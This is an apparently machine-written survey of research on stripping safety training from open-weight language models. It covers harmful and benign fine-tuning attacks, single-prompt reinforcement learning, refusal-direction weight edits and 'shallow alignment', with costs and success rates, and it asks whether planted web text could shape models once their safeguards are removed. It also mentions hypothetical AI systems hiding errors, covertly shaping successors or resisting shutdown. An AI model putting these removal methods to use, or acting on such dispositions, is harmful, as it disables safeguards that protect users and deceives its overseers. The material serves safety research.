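# How cheaply safety training can be removed from open-weight models, and whether removal brings back what pretraining taught

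## Pretraining, safety training and what happens after release

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train such a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. Anyone who downloads it can train it further, and it is well established that a small amount of further training removes much of that refusal. Researchers disagree about how the model behaves afterwards, particularly whether it returns to behavior it learned from the web text its developer first trained it on. If it does, people who publish text on the web today might influence how altered copies of future models behave. Publishing text with that aim is called seeding, and its value depends partly on how models are made and who can alter them.

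### From web text to assistant

Pretraining starts with a model whose parameters are random. The model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a training program adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, the program maximises the sum of log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t. This sum has no term for truth or safety. The model learns grammar, facts and how different kinds of speaker behave, because all of these help it predict text.

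Most developers say little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a model family with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers started with 252.6 billion documents collected between 2013 and 2024. Filtering by length, repetition, language and similar features cut these to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mix, which also includes academic papers and computer code, comes to about 5.9 trillion tokens.

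Midtraining follows, a shorter stage with the same next-token objective but selected data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues favoured mathematics, code and question answering, and included examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for later training. A brief extension stage then trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Because a modern base model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text during midtraining, a model that "returned to its base" would not return to a raw imitation of the web.

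Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, generally in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning applies next-token training to example conversations. Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For this step, Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation, which measures the change in each answer's probability against a frozen copy of the model. This discourages the model from drifting far from where it began. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

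| Stage | Olmo 3 Think, 32B | Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, run twice and averaged | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-document extension | 100 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.2 billion tokens | 3.4 billion tokens |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | 260,000 pairs |
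| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | about 172,000 prompts |

For the 32B reasoning model, supervised fine-tuning used less than one per cent as many tokens as pretraining. The difference in time was smaller, with base training taking about 47 days and post-training about nine, much of the latter spent on repeated runs and testing. The team extended post-training after the first release with another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors, which was roughly 12 per cent of the processor time used for pretraining, based on the team's figures.

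Safety training is only part of that layer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train their own models on the Olmo 3 Instruct data. They counted 150,000 safety examples among its 2.15 million conversations, or about seven per cent. In preference training, 26,000 of the 270,000 pairs were safety examples. They describe the safety data as aimed mostly at misuse, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous help. It has much less to do with whether an AI system would deceive its operators or seek power.

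### Knowledge, refusal and disposition

Suppose a company uses an AI system to look after its servers. The system has the knowledge to explain how someone might alter an audit log, the record of who did what. When a user asks it to write a program that falsifies the log, it declines. This is a refusal, a response to a particular kind of request. Later, working alone, the system makes a mistake that the log records, and it can leave the entry or delete it. If it tends to delete such entries and to conceal its errors in other settings too, it has a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations.

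A model's knowledge, refusals and inclinations can vary independently. A model may know how to alter a log and refuse to help a user do it, yet still be inclined to do it for its own ends. A model stripped of its refusals may write the falsifying program on request but never tamper with anything unasked. So a test in which a stripped model answers dangerous questions is evidence that it has lost its refusals, but doesn't show what it is inclined to do.

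Dispositions are harder to measure than the other two. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option, and measured how often a model chose the misaligned one. In one scenario, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' specification or, covertly, to the system's own values. A base model has no single character and will continue a villain's lines as readily as a saint's, so the prompt must also specify a character, such as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces when asked to play a given character. Choosing between two written options is quite different from acting in a real task, where no one lays the options out.

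The distinction also affects what developers can achieve by filtering training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that removing whole scientific or engineering domains can build durable safeguards, but removing text related to simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. Results about knowledge therefore may not hold for dispositions.

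### Who can retrain a released model

Full fine-tuning continues training a model on new data and can change every parameter. It needs much more memory than running the model does, because the training program must store several extra numbers for each parameter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* says it usually requires about ten times as many processors as running the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that expense. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the model computes with

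W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling constant. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, with r (the rank) small. Training then adjusts r(m + n) numbers where full fine-tuning would adjust mn. For a square matrix of side 4,096 and a rank of 16, that is about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. The two trained matrices form an adapter, a small file that a user can load on top of the original model, pass to someone else or take off again. Training one takes only slightly more hardware than running the model.

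Thinking Machines, which sells fine-tuning and so has an interest in the result, found that LoRA matched the quality of full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. It fell behind when a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. Independent results summarised in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) are a little less favourable. Across more than 100 tasks on an older model, LoRA averaged about two points below full fine-tuning, with wider gaps on code and mathematics. On a Llama model, a large enough adapter closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. LoRA seems well suited to changing how a model responds but less suited to teaching it a large body of new material.

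The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning may affect reversion, the movement of a fine-tuned model back towards its base model's behaviour. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which models tuned with LoRA stayed closer to their pretrained knowledge than fully fine-tuned models did. Two copies of a model whose safety training was removed by different methods may therefore retain different amounts of what they learned in pretraining.

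Anyone with the weights and the hardware can use either method, and those without the hardware can rent it. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, takes a simple script and spreads the training over many processors. It opened to everyone in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company has since released its own model, Inkling, which users can download in full or fine-tune on Tinker. Google rents out the same kind of training. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and GLM families, some of which can be fully fine-tuned and others only through adapters. The finished weights go into the customer's storage, and the customer can run them elsewhere.

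With closed models, the developer keeps the weights and does the training. A customer uploads examples and gets access to an altered model on the developer's servers. OpenAI opened such a service in August 2023, and thousands of organisations used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI is now closing it. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Google has offered tuning of its Gemini 2.5 models through small adapters. In a post on Google's developer forum titled *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer preparing for the shutdown of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scheduled for June 2026, wrote that no Gemini 3 model yet supported tuning. At these two companies, at least, customers' access to fine-tuning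 has lagged or shrunk while the market for retraining open models has grown.

Developers of closed models can also protect them with filters. One program may check a request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. Both run on the developer's computers. Open weights contain only the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside them, but the user decides whether to switch it on, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Any safeguard that constrains someone who has the weights therefore has to be in the weights themselves, which fine-tuning changes.

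A developer also cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, it restored the previous version for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not roll back for everyone. Many people use open-weight models. In September 2026, Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

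### The chain from planted text to behaviour

For cheap removal to make seeding more worthwhile, five things have to happen in order:

1. The planted text enters a model's training corpus.
2. The base model learns a disposition from it.
3. Safety training hides the disposition without removing it.
4. Someone strips the safety training.
5. The disposition shows in what the stripped model does.

The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of its five steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If every step had a 50% chance, the sequence would succeed about 3% of the time. If removing the safety training were certain to work and the other chances stayed the same, that would rise to about 6%. The 50% chances are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Even so, the low cost of removal can't settle how likely the whole sequence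 is, because it mainly affects one of the five steps.

Each step can fail. Planted text may never reach the model. The Olmo 3 filters discarded about 85 per cent of the web documents they examined. Because duplicates are also removed, publishing the same page many times may not give it more weight. Other developers use different filters and mostly don't disclose them, so a person planting text cannot know what will get through.

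Text that gets through may teach the model a fact without changing its behavior. For example, a model can learn from many stories that AI systems resist being shut down, yet be no more likely to resist shutdown itself. The model may also learn something too narrow to matter. When Tice and colleagues added documents about misaligned AI to pretraining, the base model made more misaligned choices in scenarios resembling those documents, but not in scenarios drawn from other sources.

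Removing safety training uncovers a disposition learned in pretraining only if the safety training had hidden it without erasing it. If safety training overwrote the disposition, there is nothing left to uncover. Safety training may also fail to hide the disposition, perhaps because the safety examples deal with misuse and the disposition concerns something else. The behaviour then appears in the released assistant, where the developer has a chance to notice it, and removing the safety training reveals nothing new.

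Where a model's weights are open, removing its safety training is the step least in doubt. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Not everyone who wants fewer refusals means harm. Hall describes how Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, turned to a Chinese open-weight model while investigating a break-in, after commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. But the person who strips a model is rarely the person who planted the text, and may, for their own reasons, pick a different model or use the stripped one for tasks where the planted disposition has no effect.

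Finally, the training that removes refusals may also hide or replace the disposition learned in pretraining. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model on examples of unsafe behaviour, so those examples alone may explain why it then acts badly. To separate their effect from that of pretraining, researchers need to compare models that differ only in their pretraining data and have had identical post-training and the same refusal-removal training.

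## How little fine-tuning removes refusals

In most experiments on removing refusals, researchers measure how often a released model complies with a set of dangerous requests, fine-tune it on a small dataset, then measure again with the same requests. Careful studies keep the test requests out of the training data, so that a model can't score highly by repeating answers it was trained on.

Studies count compliance in different ways. The simplest method is to search answers for stock refusals such as "I can't help with that", so a rambling or useless answer counts as compliance. Some researchers read the answers themselves, and others have a second language model grade them. StrongREJECT, a common set of test requests, comes with a grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An average of 0.85 doesn't mean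 that the model complied with 85 per cent of requests, so it isn't directly comparable with a refusal rate.

All these measures test how a model responds to harmful requests. They don't test whether it would do harm that nobody requested, so a high score is evidence that the model has lost its refusals, not that it has bad goals.

### Training on harmful examples

Four teams published the main early results within weeks of each other in late 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat directly and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, using 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, trained eight open-weight chat models from five organisations on 100 examples. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA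 Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained the largest Llama 2 model on one processor. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, through the same OpenAI service.

| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Reported cost | What the study counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
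| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | under $0.20 | answers that GPT-4 graded most harmful, out of 330 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 | not given | the same | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 100 | one processor-hour | violations on 200 questions, partly checked by hand | 0% | 99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 70B | dataset withheld | under $200 | answers without a refusal, out of 783 | 5% | 99.4% |
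| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | under $245 | answers that a person judged harmful, out of 59 | 6.8% | 94.9% |

Adding data beyond a few dozen examples made little difference. Qi and colleagues measured a harmfulness rate of 50 per cent in Llama-2-7b-Chat after fine-tuning on ten examples, and 80 per cent after fifty or a hundred. The ten-example run updated the model's parameters only five times. Yang and colleagues measured a violation rate of 93 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 50 examples, and 100 per cent with 500.

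The models also stopped refusing on topics that the training data didn't cover. Yang and colleagues left illegal activity, hate speech and malware out of the training examples, then tested the models on them. They trained only in English, yet the 13-billion-parameter Llama model gave violating answers to 98.5 per cent of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5 per cent in French. A hundred examples could hardly have taught the model what it needed for these answers. It already had the knowledge and the languages, and the training removed its refusals.

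Fine-tuning left the models' ordinary abilities mostly intact. The 70-billion-parameter model that Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned scored 0.63 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, up from 0.62. The GPT-4 model that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned fell from 0.820 to 0.813 on the same test. Given 16 more demanding requests, it answered ten at once but refused the other six until the researchers drew it into a longer conversation. Zhan and colleagues did this work as part of a testing exercise with OpenAI, which afterwards began filtering some harmful prompts, but their training examples still got past the filters.

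Costs fell quickly after that. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing safety training from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in five minutes for under 50 cents, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. These figures cover only processor time, whereas the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent also paid for generating the training examples. The fine-tuning needs to be done only once, because it produces an adapter of less than 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model.

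A comparison with the original training gives a sense of the scale. Yang and colleagues put the safety data for Llama 2 Chat at about 100,000 examples. Their own 100 examples come to

100 / 100,000 = 0.1%

of that number. They went over their examples repeatedly, so it may be fairer to compare the number of times each model saw an example. If Meta used each of its examples only once, the share for the 13-billion-parameter model is still below 2 per cent.

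For processor time, Olmo 3 provides a yardstick, because its developers published their figures. The last 21 days of reinforcement learning for its 32-billion-parameter model, on 224 processors, amount to

21 × 24 × 224 ≈ 113,000 processor-hours.

The single hour that Yang and colleagues needed is about 0.0009 per cent of this. Their model was about two and a half times smaller, and adjusting for size raises the share to roughly 0.002 per cent. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the two models had different developers and hardware, and Llama 2 probably received much less post-training than Olmo 3. If Llama 2 received a hundredth as much, the share would be 0.2 per cent.

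More safety data of the same kind doesn't seem to have helped. The models that Yang and colleagues attacked had received between 70,000 and 200,000 safety examples, where the number was known, and all of them ended with violation rates of 98 per cent or more. A weaker attack might have revealed differences between them, since fine-tuning on 100 examples took every model close to the maximum violation rate.

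### Training on harmless examples

A filter that rejects harmful training data would stop the simplest of these attacks on a company's fine-tuning service. Qi and colleagues therefore wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to adopt an obedient persona. The harmfulness rate rose from zero to 87.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples.

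That dataset had a harmful purpose, although its content was harmless. The same team also used ordinary public datasets that developers rely on to make models more useful. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
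| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

These increases are large for training that nobody intended to affect safety, though most requests still failed. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than other kinds, for both models and all the datasets.

Narrower datasets have a similar effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on school mathematics, sentiment classification, and code. Attack success rose after each, and rose further when the data included harmful examples.

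Much of the recent work tries to identify which harmless examples weaken safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier research that pointed to lists, bullet points and mathematical formats. A person checking the data would have no reason to remove these, because an answer's format has no obvious connection with safety. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless examples by risk and compares training on the 1,000 riskiest with training on the 1,000 least risky. Models trained on the riskiest examples gave harmful answers in several categories, while those trained on the least risky kept next-word probabilities on harmful requests close to the original model's.

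Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also scored individual examples in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, and they tracked a model's safety during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 5,000 examples from Dolly and had another model rate the safety of its answers. The rating fell only from about 5 to about 4 while the parameters were changing fastest, then dropped below 1 as the changes slowed. A developer who tested the model early in such a run might conclude that the data was safe. The result comes from one model and one dataset, although the researchers found their risk scores useful on others.

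Researchers have also begun to construct harmless data to remove refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewrites ordinary prompts so that the training answers, which remain harmless, differ more from what the model would have said before fine-tuning. Screening training data for dangerous content would not catch such a dataset.

Not every fine-tuned model has lost its safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested public fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen models, including some designed to refuse less. Most scored worse overall than the models they came from, but the largest average loss was in general ability, at a little over nine percentage points in both families. On a test for excessive refusals, the Qwen fine-tunes did worse than the originals by 20 points on average, while the Llama ones did slightly better. The paper calls this pattern "not a uniform safety collapse". Ordinary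 fine-tuning weakens refusals unpredictably, and there are more reliable ways to remove them.

### How the training objective changes the result

The same data can enter training through different objectives. One of them, odds ratio preference optimisation, or ORPO, combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, write it as

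L = −log p(y⁺ | x) − λ log σ(log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x))

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the better answer, y⁻ the worse one, σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ a weight. Training lowers L, which makes y⁺ more probable both in itself and by comparison with y⁻.

Vennemeyer and colleagues used LoRA to compare six training objectives on four tasks: mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They measured the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, so their results concern resistance to such prompts more than refusal of plain requests. The objectives hardly differed after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, jailbreak success had risen fastest under supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and was lowest under ORPO.

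Safety came with some loss of ability. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO model had an attack success rate of 8.7 per cent and solved 60 per cent of the problems. Inoculation prompting, an alternative, adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked for it. The model trained this way had an attack success rate of 9.3 per cent and solved 73.5 per cent of the problems.

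However, the evidence for a general ranking is thin. Averaged over all amounts of training, attack success on mathematics ranged from 6.8 per cent for ORPO to 11.5 per cent for an objective that penalises movement away from the original model. The paper describes that objective as protective, yet it had the worst average. On the other three tasks, every objective averaged between 10.8 and 12.4 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers also used unsafe answers as the rejected examples for the preference objectives, which may explain some of ORPO's advantage, although direct preference optimisation used the same examples and did worse.

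With harmful data, the ranking can reverse. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tested ways of deliberately making models unsafe, and compared ORPO, training only a small adapter, with supervised fine-tuning of every parameter. On Google's Gemma 2, the most resistant model tested, ORPO reached an unsafety score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for supervised fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, because ORPO trains the model to favour whichever answer the data marks as better, and someone who wants a compliant model can mark the harmful one. The choice of training objective can reduce accidental damage but doesn't protect against someone who controls the data.

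Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave their models a questionnaire about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Agreement with its statements generally rose with more training, but not significantly under ORPO or the objective that penalises movement. The questionnaire comes closer to measuring disposition than counting answers to harmful requests does, but a model that agrees with a statement may not act on it.

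### Newer models and stronger attacks

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that training on a single request, with no example answer, had removed the safety training of 15 open-weight models. The models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters and included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families. The accompanying paper, *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), describes the method, a form of reinforcement learning that developers normally use to improve a model's behaviour. Microsoft's researchers had a second model give the highest scores to answers that complied with the request. The request was fairly mild, but gpt-oss-20b afterwards became more compliant in every category of harm on a standard test.

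Training on a single prompt gives the model much more feedback than one written example would, because the model produces many answers to that prompt and receives a score for each. In practice, an attacker no longer has to collect harmful answers, which was much of the work in 2023.

Models used to be hard to compare because every team chose its own attacks and tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two used harmless data, six used harmful data, and the ninth altered the model's internal signals while it was running, without changing its weights. For each model and attack, the team tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. The figures therefore show what a persistent attacker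 could achieve, and a typical first attempt would achieve less.

Every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was harmful fine-tuning on examples that also contained jailbreaks, which averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning and 0.81 for the same attack with LoRA. Attacks using harmless data were much less effective, averaging 0.35 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.85 for malicious attacks. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences against tampering, which mostly failed.

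Without the limit on lost ability, the configuration that maximised the harmfulness score for Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy on the knowledge test from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model complies with dangerous requests but gives little useful help, so a study that reports only compliance can exaggerate the danger.

Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so an ordinary assistant can be highly compliant as released. Nobody would take that score as a sign of hostile goals, and a similar score reached through fine-tuning calls for the same caution.

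Hossain and colleagues also attacked base models. After tampering, the Qwen3 assistants were somewhat less harmful than the corresponding base models, while the Llama 3 assistants were somewhat more harmful. The Llama assistants and base models refused at similar rates, and the assistants seem to have scored as more harmful because they gave better answers. If so, they kept some of what post-training taught them about answering questions even after losing their refusals, and tampering did not simply turn them back into the base models.

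Larger models were no more resistant in the few tests the team ran. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families.

### The safety gap as models grow

If a larger model loses its refusals as easily as a small one, removing them exposes more dangerous capability. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has tried to measure this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests, and the safety gap as the difference in this capability between a model with its refusals removed and the version its developer released.

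Testing the capability directly would require a collection of dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. The team used a substitute:

effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Most of the test's questions are harmless. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers.

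Researchers tested Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The released Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous biology questions. After training on 51 harmful examples, or after an edit to the weights that suppresses refusal without any training, compliance rose to as much as 95 per cent. Accuracy barely changed, so the safety training had taught the models to withhold this knowledge without removing it.

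Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest. If both models comply with 90 per cent of requests once their safety training is removed, their effective capabilities (accuracy times compliance rate) are 0.55 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50 and 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77. For most of the released versions, effective capability stays below 0.05 at every size. A developer who tests only the released versions would therefore see almost no change in risk as its models grow, even though the larger models are more capable once someone removes their safety training.

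The multiplication probably understates how much size matters. A model that knows nothing would score 25 per cent by guessing among the four options, so 55 per cent accuracy represents less knowledge than it appears to. The measure may also overstate the danger because, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, a model could do well on harmless multiple-choice questions and still be poor at answering dangerous open-ended ones.

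Removing refusals by fine-tuning also worsened the models' answers to harmless trivia questions. These answers were typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing refusals by editing the weights caused almost no loss. This difference had not appeared on the multiple-choice test, so two models with their refusals removed can have the same knowledge score and similar compliance but still differ noticeably in how well they answer.

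## Why a small amount of training is enough

Training on a hundred examples can undo safety training that used a hundred thousand, which suggests that the larger dataset changed less inside the model than its size implies. Training can stop a model from producing a kind of output in two ways. It may erase the mechanism that produces the output, so that the model would have to learn it again, or it may suppress the output by leaving the mechanism in place but making it unlikely to be used. Suppression takes less training to reverse, because the model only has to start using a mechanism it already has.

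How quickly a behaviour returns doesn't show whether the model retained it from pretraining or learned it anew, because a model can learn some simple behaviours just as quickly for the first time. Researchers therefore examine the model's parameters and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

### Toxic output after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced how preference training made GPT-2 Medium, a small base model from 2019, produce less toxic text. Such a model passes a list of numbers, x, through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Part of each layer computes

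output = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where each kᵢ is a fixed pattern and σ converts the match between x and kᵢ into a strength. The layer then adds the vector vᵢ to x in that proportion, which makes certain words more likely to come next. Using a classifier trained to recognise toxic comments, the team found vectors that promote insults and obscenities. Subtracting just one of them from the activations cut the toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

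The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation with pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, which reduced toxicity to 0.208. The toxic vectors and all other parameters had barely changed, but many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted x so that it no longer matched the patterns that switch the toxic vectors on. An edit affecting only seven of these vectors brought toxicity back to 0.458, almost exactly the original level, without worsening the model's predictions of ordinary text.

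This is stronger evidence of suppression than a fine-tuning attack would be. The edit gave the model no toxic examples to learn from, so the behaviour must already have been there. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small because preference training penalises movement away from the original model.

But bypassing the toxic vectors is only part of the explanation. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) set the 256 most toxic vectors in each of several pretrained models to their activation levels after preference training, and changed nothing else. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest must come from other parts of the network. It may also be suppression, but the results for the toxic vectors alone can't establish that.

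In this experiment, a pretrained tendency survived preference training and returned at full strength, but it was a very simple tendency to use certain words, with no goal or character behind it. GPT-2 Medium also isn't an assistant, and the test prompts were chosen because they tend to draw out abuse.

### The first few words of a reply

Unlike toxic language, refusals nearly always start the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 per cent of the harmful requests they tested. They argue that safety training mostly changes these openings, and call the result shallow alignment.

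Their best evidence comes from base models. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. For Google's Gemma base model it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Pretraining had already taught both models how a text continues after such an opening, so safety training can achieve most of its effect just by making the opening more likely.

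The arithmetic of next-token prediction allows this shortcut. The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

where h₁ is its first token. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing the first factor alone, even if the second stays high. To check whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues compared the chat models with their base models on harmful answers, one token at a time. The predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases.

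Fine-tuning on harmful examples also has its largest effect on the opening of the answer. The chat model gives compliant openings a very low probability, so training makes large corrections to them. With 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two parameter updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

Safety training concentrates on the opening of a response for a similar reason. Once a refusal has begun, the rest is easy to predict, so training changes little in how the model writes the later tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this mathematically, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning all share the problem. People also rarely write training examples in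 which an answer starts to give dangerous instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once gets no feedback on what it would have written if it had started to comply.

Qi and colleagues tested whether protecting the opening of a response during fine-tuning would preserve safety. They used a training objective that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 4.6 per cent with this objective and 88.9 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, the rates were 3.2 per cent with the objective and 23.4 per cent without it, and the model learned the task nearly as well. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could use such an objective, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune without it.

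The account also implies that deeper safety training should be harder to remove, but the results are mixed. The same team trained the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied to the model, the attack success rate dropped from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent. The model also kept more of its safety training when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still removed it, although less completely in several cases, so shallowness can't be the only reason safety training is fragile.

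Safety training can be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text throughout the reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with the standard method. This made the models more resistant to attacks that begin their reply with harmful text, but such attacks are a much weaker test than retraining.

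### A few directions and a few parameters

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal. The activations at any moment are a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppressing activity along this direction disabled the models' refusals on a set of 100 harmful instructions, while adding activity along it made them refuse harmless ones.

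This predicts that someone can remove refusals while leaving the rest of the model nearly intact. That fits the results of Dombrowski's team, whose weight edit damaged the models' other answers much less than fine-tuning did.

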